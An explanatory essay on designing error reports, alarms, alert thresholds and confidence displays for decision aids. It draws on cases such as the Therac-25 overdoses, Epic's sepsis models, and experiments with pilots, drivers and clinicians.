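A usable error report includes what is wrong, which input is affected, which outputs depend on it, what still works, and what to do next. The pilots of Air France flight 447 saw messages about the lost functions, but none that named the airspeed readings as the cause, so they weren't told what was wrong or which input was affected.

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, displayed error messages that contained almost no information. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. In March 1986, an operator at a clinic in Texas selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The quick correction triggered a software fault, and the machine set itself up wrongly. When she started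 the treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause".

A sheet attached to the machine explained code 54 only as a "dose input 2" error. According to a technician from the manufacturer, this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The screen showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested, which looked like an underdose. A pause in treatment indicated a minor problem, and the operator could resume by pressing one key, P. She was used to such interruptions and pressed it. The patient had already felt something like an electric shock and was trying to get up when the second dose hit him. He had probably received around a hundred times the intended dose, and he died of the effects five months later.

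| Part of the report | What the operator had | What she needed |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | A code number | The delivered dose does not match the request and may be far too high |
| Which input | "Dose input 2", on a separate sheet | The dose monitor |
| Which outputs are affected | Nothing | The reading of 6 units may be false |
| What still works | "Treatment pause" | The beam is off and the room is safe to enter |
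| What to do next | A key to proceed | Do not resume; go to the patient; call the physicist |

The screen should show the most urgent parts first: "POSSIBLE OVERDOSE. Beam off. Go to the patient now. Do not resume. Dose reading (6 of 202 units) may be wrong. Call the physicist." The machine could not detect whether the dose was too high or too low, so the message has to warn of the more dangerous possibility. The software should also block the P key until a physicist has cleared the fault, because people under pressure do not always read messages.

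Better wording might have prevented the second overdose but not the first, which the patient had received before any message appeared. Leveson and Turner trace the accidents to many causes, including faulty software and the removal of hardware safeguards that earlier models had. Operators would also soon ignore a clear message if it appeared too often, and Leveson and Turner report that a therapist at another clinic saw an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

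### Showing the condition or giving a command

The last part of an error report is a command for what to do next, and it can be wrong. Sarter and Schroeder tested how much this matters by having 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed the icing condition, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. The correct response depends on where the ice is. If ice makes the wing stall, the pilot should lower the nose, but if it makes the tail stall, lowering the nose can make things worse.

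Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid. The harm was greatest with the command display and in icing conditions that the pilots did not know well. With only nine pilots per group, the size of the difference between the displays is uncertain. A plausible explanation for the difference is that a pilot who sees "ice on the tail" can compare that with how the aircraft is handling, whereas a pilot who sees "raise the nose" has to work out the reason for the instruction before he can doubt it. The steering bars that probably misled a pilot on flight 447 were also a command display.

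Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays are preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. An error report should still include the next step. In the examples here, the steps are to weigh the patient again, look at him, or call someone, which do little harm if the report is false. A command like "Give 5.3 litres of fluid" is different because a patient can die from it. Designers can safely give commands that gather information or stop something dangerous, provided that stopping is itself safe. When the action is hard to reverse, they should show the condition and the evidence. If the operator has no time to weigh the evidence, a command may be the only useful signal, but the aid then has to be far more reliable.

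### Urgency and the source of an alarm

Operators with several messages on the screen also need to know which to deal with first. IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for medical equipment alarms, bases an alarm's priority on how bad the harm could be and how soon it could happen.

| Possible harm if nobody responds | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
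| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

"Immediate" means there is usually too little time to correct the problem by hand, and "prompt" means there is usually enough. High-priority alarms flash red, medium ones flash yellow, and low ones show a steady yellow or cyan. Each level also has its own sound pattern, so a nurse with her back to the screen can tell the levels apart.

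The standard also separates physiological alarms, which concern the patient, from technical alarms, which concern the equipment. These correspond roughly to alerts and error reports. The type of alarm doesn't determine its priority. A detached electrode may matter little for a patient about to go home, but for someone with an unstable heart it means the monitor can no longer detect a cardiac arrest. "Malfunction 54" was a technical alarm that deserved the highest priority, but the machine presented it as a pause.

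American and European rules for large aircraft use a similar scale. A warning requires the crew to notice and respond immediately, a caution requires them to notice immediately and respond later, and an advisory requires them to be aware of a condition that may need a response later. Warnings are red and cautions amber or yellow, while advisories may not be red or green. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. An alert must also give the crew the information they need to identify the condition and decide what to do, so a code number alone would not meet the rules.

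Neither scale has a place for confidence, and designers should show it separately from urgency. A possible stroke flagged with 55% confidence needs a faster response than a cold flagged with 99% confidence. An operator can read both at a glance if colour shows urgency and a number shows confidence. But if red can mean either "dangerous" or "unsure", she has to work out which each time.

IEC 60601-1-8 applies to medical electrical equipment, so it does not automatically cover a sepsis alert in a patient's electronic chart, but developers of such software can still follow it. A high risk of sepsis would be a physiological alarm, and it belongs in the "prompt" column because treatment is urgent but not needed within seconds. An impossible temperature or an "indeterminate" result would be a technical alarm. A steady low-priority message would be enough if the patient is walking and talking, but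 the message should be more prominent if the patient is deteriorating, because losing the score removes a safeguard.

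## Setting the thresholds for alerts and for withholding an answer

### The cost-based threshold

Someone has to decide how high a patient's risk must be before an alert appears. Hospitals often pick a sensitivity first, as San Diego did when it set COMPOSER to catch 80% of cases, and accept the false alarms that result. A more direct method starts from the harm each kind of mistake does.

Take a patient with a calibrated sepsis risk of p. If the software raises an alert, the chance that it is false is 1 − p. Call the cost of a false alarm C_false, which includes the nurse's time and perhaps a blood test or antibiotics that the patient did not need. If the software stays silent, the chance of a missed case is p, and the cost of a miss, C_miss, is the extra harm to the patient because nobody acted then. An alert is worthwhile if silence has the higher expected cost:

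p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. By the same formula, a hospital that alerts at 20% is treating a miss as only four times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody there has discussed it. Clinicians may find it easier to say how many healthy patients they would check to find one with sepsis than to name a probability.

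C_miss covers only the harm that an alert would have prevented. If a doctor has already started antibiotics for sepsis, a missed alert does the patient no harm, however dangerous sepsis is. A hospital whose staff recognise most cases early should therefore use a lower C_miss, and a higher threshold, than it would if it considered only the death rate from sepsis.

The formula also needs a true probability. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that the score of Epic's current sepsis model is not a probability. Epic recommended a score of 25 as a threshold for first evaluations. A hospital that wants to alert at a 5% risk has to find out from its own patients which score corresponds to that risk, rather than set the threshold at 5.

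### Moving the threshold

The table shows an invented emergency department that sees 1,000 patients in ten shifts, 50 of them with sepsis. The scores are calibrated. In the last column, each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 19.

| Alert at a risk of | Alerts per shift | True alerts in ten shifts | False alerts in ten shifts | Missed cases in ten shifts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
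| 50% | 2 | 13 | 7 | 37 | 710 |
| 20% | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 500 |
| 10% | 11 | 34 | 76 | 16 | 380 |
| 5% | 21 | 41 | 169 | 9 | 340 |
| 2% | 41 | 47 | 363 | 3 | 420 |

The cost is lowest at a threshold of 5%, as the formula predicts. With each step down the table, the number of added alerts grows and the number of additional cases found shrinks. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% adds 100 alerts and finds seven more patients with sepsis, while lowering it again to 2% adds another 200 alerts and finds six more patients.

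At the 5% threshold, about one alert in five is true. The share is well above 5% because the threshold is the lowest risk that triggers an alert, and most patients who trigger one have a higher risk. Staff who hear "we alert at 5%" may expect only one alert in 20 to be true.

All these figures assume that nurses respond to every alert in the same way, however many there are. If they instead act on 80% of alerts at the 10% threshold, where nearly one in three is true, but on only half at the 5% threshold, they act on 27 true alerts at 10% and about 20 at 5%. This happens even though the lower threshold identifies seven more patients. Nurses would have to act on about two thirds of the alerts at the lower threshold to respond to as many true alerts as they do at the higher one.

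The formula fails here because it applies to one patient at a time, but a false alarm for one patient can change how a nurse responds to the next. Adding a fixed amount to C_false would only partly fix this, since the harm from one more false alarm depends on how many there already are. A hospital has to compare the overall effect of each threshold, using the response rates it observes at each.

### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

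The simplest theory is that false alarms reduce only compliance (acting on alerts) and misses reduce only reliance (trusting silence). *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes a 2006 experiment by Dixon and Wickens that largely supports this theory. Participants flew ten simulated missions while watching gauges for system failures, helped by an alarm that either gave false alarms or missed failures. They did worse on the gauges when the alarm gave false alarms, and worse on the flying tasks when it missed failures. The second result makes sense, because someone who cannot trust silence has to keep looking at the gauges and has less attention left for flying.

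In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested alarms that were right 60% of the time and made either only misses or only false alarms. Misses affected only reliance, but false alarms affected both reliance and compliance. People with the false-alarm version also did worse at the tracking task than people with no alarm. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler found the same asymmetry. The share of alerts that were true affected how people responded to silence, but the trustworthiness of silence did not affect how they responded to alerts.

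A likely reason is that people notice false alarms more easily than missed cases. A nurse who checks a patient and finds nothing wrong has seen the software fail, and may conclude that she can't trust it when it gives no alert either. If it misses a case, she may never find out. If this explanation is right, lowering the alert threshold can backfire in two ways, because nurses ignore more alerts and also repeat checks that the lack of an alert should have made unnecessary.

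Misses are sometimes worse than false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a tracking task while an alert warned them of other aircraft. As false alarms became more common, the pilots complied with the alert less but did better at the tracking task. An alert with four false alarms for every miss led to better results than one with equal numbers of each. This may be because pilots can dismiss a false alarm with a look at the traffic display, whereas misses force them to watch it constantly.

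People seem much less likely to ignore alarms when they can check them. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) with a simulated chemical plant, in which between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. When participants could not check the alarms and at most half were true, many ignored a large share of them. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even when checking took more effort. When the workload on their other task increased, they ignored more alarms again.

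A sepsis alert is in principle easy to check, because the patient is in the next room. The experiments suggest that a ward can cope with many false alarms as long as nurses have time to check them, and that the same threshold may fail on a busy night. Schuler's meta-analysis, which combines several studies of people doing two tasks at once, is consistent with this. People were more likely to follow an alarm without checking it when more of the alarms were true. Most of this evidence comes from volunteers who met many failures in an hour or two, so it is not a sound basis for predicting exactly how often nurses who see one true case a week will follow an alert.

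### The 70% rule

In a well-known 2007 analysis, Wickens and Dixon estimated how accurate an alarm must be to help at all. They collected 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one, and scored each by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance. They then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability, meaning its overall accuracy. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

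The FAA, the American aviation regulator, wanted such a figure for Conflict Probe, software that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated Wickens and Dixon's analysis with stricter methods. They removed seven of the original studies, mostly because these lacked a proper comparison without an aid, and added three. They also used the size of each effect rather than only its statistical significance. The crossover came out at 65%, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%, so this is only weak confirmation of the earlier figure.

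Only two of the 12 studies found harm below the crossover, and both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Without them, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossover. The general finding that more reliable aids help more has held up. The evidence for the 70% figure is weak, and the figure probably applies better to people who use an aid while flying a simulated aircraft than to everyone else.

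Like any measure of overall accuracy, reliability is misleading when events are rare. In the invented department, the 50% threshold is 96% reliable but misses 37 of the 50 patients with sepsis, and the 5% threshold is only 82% reliable. The FAA analysts had the same problem with Conflict Probe. Its reliability was well above the interval for the crossover if they counted the times it correctly gave no alert for pairs of aircraft that passed at some distance, and below the interval if they counted none.

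Rein and colleagues found no reliable link between an aid's positive predictive value and its benefit. In one visual search experiment, only 23% of alerts were true, yet people still did much better with the aid than without it. A false alert in that experiment only made them glance at the wrong place. A hospital therefore cannot look up a minimum predictive value either, and has to consider how much time and effort a check takes its own staff.

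### Likelihood alarms

A likelihood alarm has several levels, each for a different range of risk, so that an operator can respond differently to strong and weak warnings. In the invented department, the 5% threshold gives the nurse 210 identical alerts in ten shifts, 41 of them true. Suppose the software instead showed "sepsis likely enough to call a doctor" above 20% and "check when you can" between 5% and 20%. The upper level would have 50 alerts, half of them true, and the lower level would have 160, one in ten of them true. The software would flag the same patients, but the nurse would know whom to see first.

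If she learned to ignore the lower level altogether, she would miss 25 patients, the same number as with an ordinary alert at 20%. The extra level is useful only if it has its own action and staff have time to carry it out.

The first well-known experiment on the idea, by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), compared a two-state alarm with a four-state one. As Schuler recounts it, participants followed a target with a joystick while monitoring numbers on a display. The four-state alarm helped only when the joystick task was hard. There were only six participants, all students, though they completed about 8,000 trials.

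Later results have been mixed. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) compared a two-state alarm with three-stage and four-stage versions and reports fewer wrong decisions with the graded alarms. But Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from three levels over two. Schuler also cites a 2017 radar experiment in which a likelihood alarm changed how readily people reported a submarine but did not make them better at telling submarines from other objects.

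The choice of comparison may explain some of the disagreement. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) note that three-stage alarms had done better than two-state alarms with a low threshold in earlier studies. People may have used the levels well, or the two-state alarm may just have gone off too often, in which case a higher threshold would have done as much good. Zirk and colleagues therefore also included a two-state alarm with a high threshold in their own comparison. They add that people faced with four stages may simplify the task by responding to neighbouring stages in the same way.

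Two alert levels for sepsis seem a reasonable start, since a nurse can respond in roughly two ways, by calling the doctor or looking at the patient. With more levels, she would have to remember distinctions that don't affect what she does.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic patient records, released its original sepsis model in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Raising alerts in a random 18% of hospitalisations would have missed about 82% of the sepsis cases.

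Epic objected that the researchers had set the threshold low, which produces more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. This is true, but even at that threshold the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases while flagging 18% of patients. Raising the threshold would have missed more cases, and lowering it to find more would have flagged well over 18% of patients. The model's AUC was 0.63, and when a score separates patients that poorly, no threshold can fix both the missed cases and the excess alerts.

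Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to about 60% of the patients the model missed, which leaves roughly 680 who had neither an alert nor timely treatment. Of the patients the model flagged, only 183 had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. By that count, staff would have had to review about 38 alerted hospitalisations for each patient the alert could have helped. This is the figure that matters for C_miss, and it is far worse than the one in eight suggested by the positive predictive value.

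Epic had reported an AUC of at least 0.76 for its sepsis model. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic had defined sepsis and its onset differently, but that its analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had used billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. A model built that way learns partly to predict what doctors are about to do, so its alerts may come when doctors no longer need them. The weaker performance was not limited to Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 patients or stays and found an AUC of 0.65.

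Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021 and released it in August 2022, according to its statement in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* gives November for the release.) The new version uses a different type of model and the international Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, and each health system can adjust the model to its own patients. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, the new version outperformed the original at all four sites and at every threshold, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

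At Michigan, a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases would raise an alert in about 19% of encounters, and 13% of these alerts would be true. The old version flagged almost the same share of hospitalisations, and 12% of its alerts were true, but it caught only 33% of cases. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the new version would catch nearly twice the share of cases with about as many alerts. Changing the old version's threshold could not have achieved this. The comparison also suggests that nurses there would hardly notice the improvement, since about seven in eight alerts would still be false. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

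The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, when the new model cannot produce a usable score without a blood count. If these cases count as missed, the share caught falls to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. A vendor can improve almost any accuracy figure by withholding scores in difficult cases, so a buyer should ask for the sensitivity among all patients with the condition.

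### Repeat alerts and limits per shift

The Epic model computes a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays above the threshold for a day has 96 high scores. If each one triggered an alert, the nurse would soon stop reading them. Most hospitals therefore need a rule for repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated one that silences further alerts about a patient for eight hours, which would cut the 96 to three. The rule considerably reduced alerts at every site, but most of the remaining ones were still false. Within a 12-hour window, a hospital would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis.

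Repeats also make published figures hard to compare. For the original model, Healthcare Innovation reports that clinicians would evaluate 15 patients to find one with eventual sepsis if each patient triggered a single alert. If they went back at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, the number would be 109. (The totals in the study give one in eight, so the 15 must rest on a stricter count of true alerts.)

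Silencing repeat alerts for a fixed period can hide a patient's decline. A nurse may check a man at 8 a.m., when his risk is 7%, and reasonably decide that he is well. If his risk reaches 40% at 11 a.m., an eight-hour silent period would hide the rise until 4 p.m. The software should therefore alert staff again during this period if the risk crosses a higher level or rises by a set amount. The silent period should also begin when someone responds to the alert, because staff learn nothing from an alert they haven't opened.

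Some hospitals may prefer to limit the number of alerts per shift, since the number of nurses is fixed. With a limit of ten, the invented department would in effect alert at a risk of slightly over 10%, which implies that a miss is about nine times as bad as a false alarm. If the clinicians believe a miss is 19 times as bad, the limit reflects a shortage of staff, and the hospital should know that it is accepting extra missed cases because of that shortage.

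A strict limit on alerts is also least suitable when many patients are at high risk. On a day with twice as many patients at every level of risk, ten alerts would cover only those above 20%. If the software stopped after the tenth alert, a very sick patient who arrived late in the shift would get none. It is safer to use the limit to choose the threshold and then let the number of alerts vary. Patients just below the threshold can go on a list, sorted by risk, that a senior nurse reads when she has time.

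### When the system should not answer

A system can also decline to answer when its confidence is too low and pass the case to the operator. The data may be good and the case simply hard, unlike when faulty or unfamiliar inputs cause an indeterminate result. To choose the cut-off, developers sort past cases by confidence and calculate the error rate among the most confident half, the most confident 70%, and so on. They then plot the error rate against the share of cases answered, which gives a risk–coverage curve. If the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, the error rate falls as the system answers fewer cases. Otherwise, the curve is flat, and withholding answers adds work for the operator without lowering the error rate among the cases the system still answers.

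The curve covers only the cases that the system answers itself. Mistakes in the cases it refers to a radiologist also affect patients, so the table, which again uses invented numbers, includes the radiologist's errors.

| Cases answered by software | Software errors | Software error rate | Cases passed on | Radiologist's errors | Errors in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85 | 8.5% | 0 | 0 | 85 |
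| 950 | 65 | 6.8% | 50 | 12 | 77 |
| 850 | 40 | 4.7% | 150 | 27 | 67 |
| 700 | 22 | 3.1% | 300 | 47 | 69 |
| 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 500 | 61 | 71 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 1,000 | 76 | 76 |

Patients do best when the software answers 850 cases, although its own results look best when it answers only half. If it answers fewer than 850, it passes the radiologist some cases that it would have read slightly better than she would. The total also leaves out her time, which is another reason to pass her fewer cases.

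The radiologist is wrong in 7.6% of all cases, but in 18% of the 150 that are hardest for the software. A developer who assumed that she would be wrong in 7.6% of the cases she received would send her 300 cases and expect 45 errors in all, but there would be 69. This mistake is easy to make because hospitals usually know, at best, a clinician's overall accuracy. The same blurred image or unusual patient can lead both her and the software to err. The people in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also struggled with the altered images that were hard for the model.

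The right comparison is between the two error rates for the same kind of case. The software should pass a case on if

(its chance of error − the operator's chance of error) × cost of an error > cost of the operator's time

If avoiding one error is worth the time of 50 readings, the software should refer a case to the radiologist when its chance of error is more than two percentage points higher than the radiologist's.

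CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, learns this comparison from past cases. For each case, it needs an existing diagnostic model's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis, but not the image. It estimates whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right at each score, and defers to the clinician where the clinician is. The scores at which it defers need not be the lowest or form a single range. On British breast screening records, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual two readers and an arbitrator, without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tests on tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial models.

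These results come from past records, in which clinicians had read an ordinary mix of cases. With the system in use, they would read only the cases it deferred, and their accuracy could rise or fall. They might take more care with each image because they have fewer to read, or they might tire from a list with no easy cases. Knowing that the system had withheld an answer could also make them more inclined to see disease. A hospital that introduces deferral therefore has to measure its clinicians' error rate again on the deferred cases, and adjust the cut-off if it differs from the rate in the records.

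## Experiments on how operators use confidence scores

After a hospital has calibrated a confidence score and chosen its thresholds, it still has to find out whether the score improves decisions. Suppose a radiologist reviews 100 yes-or-no readings from software, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without a confidence score, she accepts 12 of the wrong readings and rejects 8 of the right ones, making 20 errors. If the score helps her accept only 8 wrong readings and reject only 4 right ones, she makes 12 errors. But if it just makes her more suspicious of every reading, she might accept 10 wrong ones and reject 16 right ones, making 26 errors.

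An operator may accept fewer wrong readings because the confidence score helps her spot them, or because she now accepts fewer readings overall. A researcher who counted only the wrong readings she accepted would report a success in both cases. An experiment therefore has to measure both the share of right advice that people accept and the share of wrong advice that they reject. If one rises while the other falls by a similar amount, the score has probably only changed how often people agree with the system. Many experiments report just one of these rates, or how much people said they trusted the system.

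### Pilots with an icing aid

The best evidence that a confidence score can help professionals is 20 years old. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other 15 also saw its confidence, updated continually.

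Pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. Pilots who doubt the aid are more willing to try the opposite response, which matters because the right response to ice on the wing can be the wrong one for ice on the tail, as in Sarter and Schroeder's earlier experiment.

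The score helped these pilots reject wrong advice, but it also led them to reject some low-confidence advice that was right. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which discusses the experiment, many of them said that they simply disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low. This strategy still helped overall, because low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, compared with 89% for high-confidence advice.

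### Students choosing uninhabited vehicles

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a similar comparison in which the score did not help. In each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel and how easily others could spot the vehicle. Conditions on the route, such as rain, could change any of these. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The students had up to 25 seconds to decide, and after each mission they learned whether they and the aid had been right. For 67 of them, the aid also showed whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%. The other 64 saw no confidence level.

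The two groups did not differ significantly in how much right advice they accepted or how much wrong advice they rejected. They also did not differ in speed, workload or trust. But when students who saw the confidence level were shown a low one, they rejected more of both the wrong and the right advice, took longer and found the work harder. The confidence level changed how often they agreed with the advice, but their ability to tell right advice from wrong was about the same at both levels.

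The contrast with the pilots probably has a lot to do with what low confidence meant. The table shows how often a person would be right in a choice between two options, if half the advice came with each level of confidence. (The pilots' real choices were less simple than this.)

| Aid | Right at high confidence | Right at low confidence | Result of accepting all advice | Result of rejecting all low-confidence advice |
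|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icing aid | 89% | 25% | 57% | 82% |
| Vehicle aid | 90% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

Always distrusting low-confidence advice works very well with the icing aid but badly with the vehicle aid. Someone with no other information should accept advice whether it is right 60% or 90% of the time, so the confidence level does not change their best choice.

The students could also check the advice themselves. Low confidence should have prompted them to check more carefully, and the longer decision times suggest that it did. To make checking easier, the researchers added a display in half of the missions that showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account. If the aid had overlooked rain, for example, the rain symbol would be missing. With this display, students accepted more correct advice, decided faster and reported less effort, but they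 did not reject more wrong advice. The display was no more useful when confidence was low. The students may have checked more carefully without knowing how to find the mistake.

The experiment found no benefit from showing the score, but with about 65 people in each group, it could easily have missed a small one. Suppose students who saw the score accepted ten percentage points more of the high-confidence advice, right or wrong, and ten points less of the low-confidence advice. Over 200 missions, they would accept 9 more right recommendations at high confidence and 6 fewer at low confidence, a net gain of 3 out of 150, or two percentage points. They would also reject 3 more of the 50 wrong ones, a gain of six points. Better calibration would not make these small improvements larger, because the scores were already calibrated. For a larger gain, the aid would need a score that separates its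 right and wrong advice more sharply.

Other laboratory experiments, by Bartlett and McCarley (2017 and 2019), support the negative result. People judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an imperfect aid. They did not use the aid any better when it also gave a numerical rating, a percentage or a likelihood ratio such as 39 to 1.

### Drivers who have to take over

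In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested 59 drivers in a simulated automated car. Drivers who could see how uncertain the car was took control faster when they needed to, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation transparency*, likewise found safer takeovers when a simulated car displayed its uncertainty, in this case as a number and a stylised heartbeat. Drivers watched the road more when uncertainty was high. But the display increased their workload and interfered with the visual task they were doing during the drive. Helldin and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that uncertainty information left drivers freer to do other things.

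The difference may come from the displays or from the other tasks. A driver searching for something on a screen has to look away from it to read a visual uncertainty display, so a sound or vibration might disturb her less. A nurse could have a similar problem if she had to keep watching a confidence score while preparing medicines.

Faster takeovers show that drivers can respond well when the automation reaches its limits, but not whether they also take over when it is working properly, which is equivalent to rejecting correct advice. An unnecessary takeover may do little harm on an empty road, but it can be dangerous if it startles the driver or if the car would have braked sooner. A low confidence reading also has to appear early enough for the driver to act on it, and a second before a collision is too late, even if the reading is accurate.

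### Clinicians

Few studies have isolated the effect of a confidence score on clinicians. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 health professionals each. Only two examined the effect of reporting an AI system's certainty, partly because the review excluded 222 studies for having too few participants. The review also found little of the other evidence that hospitals need. Two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical work, and one followed clinicians' use of AI over time.

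In one of the two studies of certainty, Knoery and colleagues (2019) gave clinicians an index of how certain the software was about its reading of a heart tracing. Jackson and colleagues report that the index improved diagnoses overall, but that performance fell when the index showed high certainty, possibly because of automation bias. An index can therefore improve diagnoses on average and still do harm in the cases that clinicians are least likely to check.

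In the other study, *Care to explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024), 220 physicians read chest radiographs with simulated AI advice. The advice came with high or low stated confidence, and with an explanation that either marked part of the image or was more general. Marking the image improved physicians' accuracy only when the advice was right. They then reached the correct diagnosis in 93% of cases with marked images and 85% with general explanations. When the advice was wrong, they were correct in only 24% and 26% of cases, respectively.

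Jackson and colleagues report that when physicians received low-confidence advice, explanations helped the experts but not the others. One plausible reason is that an expert who sees a low score and a marked area can judge whether the area looks abnormal, while a less experienced doctor may be no surer after looking. However, the study cannot show how physicians would have done with the same advice and no confidence score.

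*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) involved many more people and found a larger benefit. The researchers had 302 clinicians choose among seven diagnoses for images of skin lesions, first alone and then with AI support. When the AI gave a probability for each diagnosis, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. A single probability that the lesion was malignant brought no such gain. Clinicians can use the seven probabilities directly to choose a diagnosis, but the probability of malignancy only helps them narrow the options.

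Clinicians received the diagnosis and the probabilities together, so the improvement does not show how much a confidence score helps on its own. They might have done as well with only the name of the most likely diagnosis. The least experienced clinicians gained most. Experts already confident of their diagnosis had little to gain, and the researchers suggested that they ignore the support. When the researchers altered the support to favour wrong diagnoses, it misled clinicians at every level of experience, so showing a probability beside a wrong diagnosis evidently does not protect the reader if that probability is high.

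In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) studied how much harm wrong advice can do. They had 27 radiologists assign breast X-rays to standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen themselves. The radiologists first read ten images with correct suggestions, then 40 more, 12 of them with wrong suggestions.

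| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| 5 very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. These differences compare accuracy with right suggestions to accuracy with wrong ones. Radiologists reading alone would also have made mistakes, so the differences do not measure how much accuracy they lost by using the aid. A 30% error rate in suggestions may also be less typical of a commercial system than of an experiment. But a run of ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one is realistic, and may have encouraged the radiologists to stop checking. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that the evidence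 of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or limited designs and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

An even smaller experiment found a similar gap between trainees and trained clinicians. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had 21 clinicians judge descriptions of real children, with or without an aid that underlined signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and trained clinicians 67%. The reported totals imply that these percentages come from only four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians, too few to show how large the gap is. Clinicians felt confident whether the suggestion was right or wrong, which is more worrying because people who feel sure have little reason to look again.

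Neither of these experiments tested whether a confidence score would have prevented the errors. Low scores on the wrong suggestions might have helped, but high scores could have made those suggestions even more persuasive.

### Uncertainty in staff planning

Showing uncertainty can also make professionals less sure of their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of how many nurses a ward would need and how many would be absent. Sixteen hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants, used the forecasts with and without a shaded band around the forecast line that showed the system's estimated range. On a scale from 1 to 7, their confidence in their decisions averaged 5.00 without the band and 3.94 with it. When they could also compare the previous month's forecasts with what had happened,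 it averaged 4.44.

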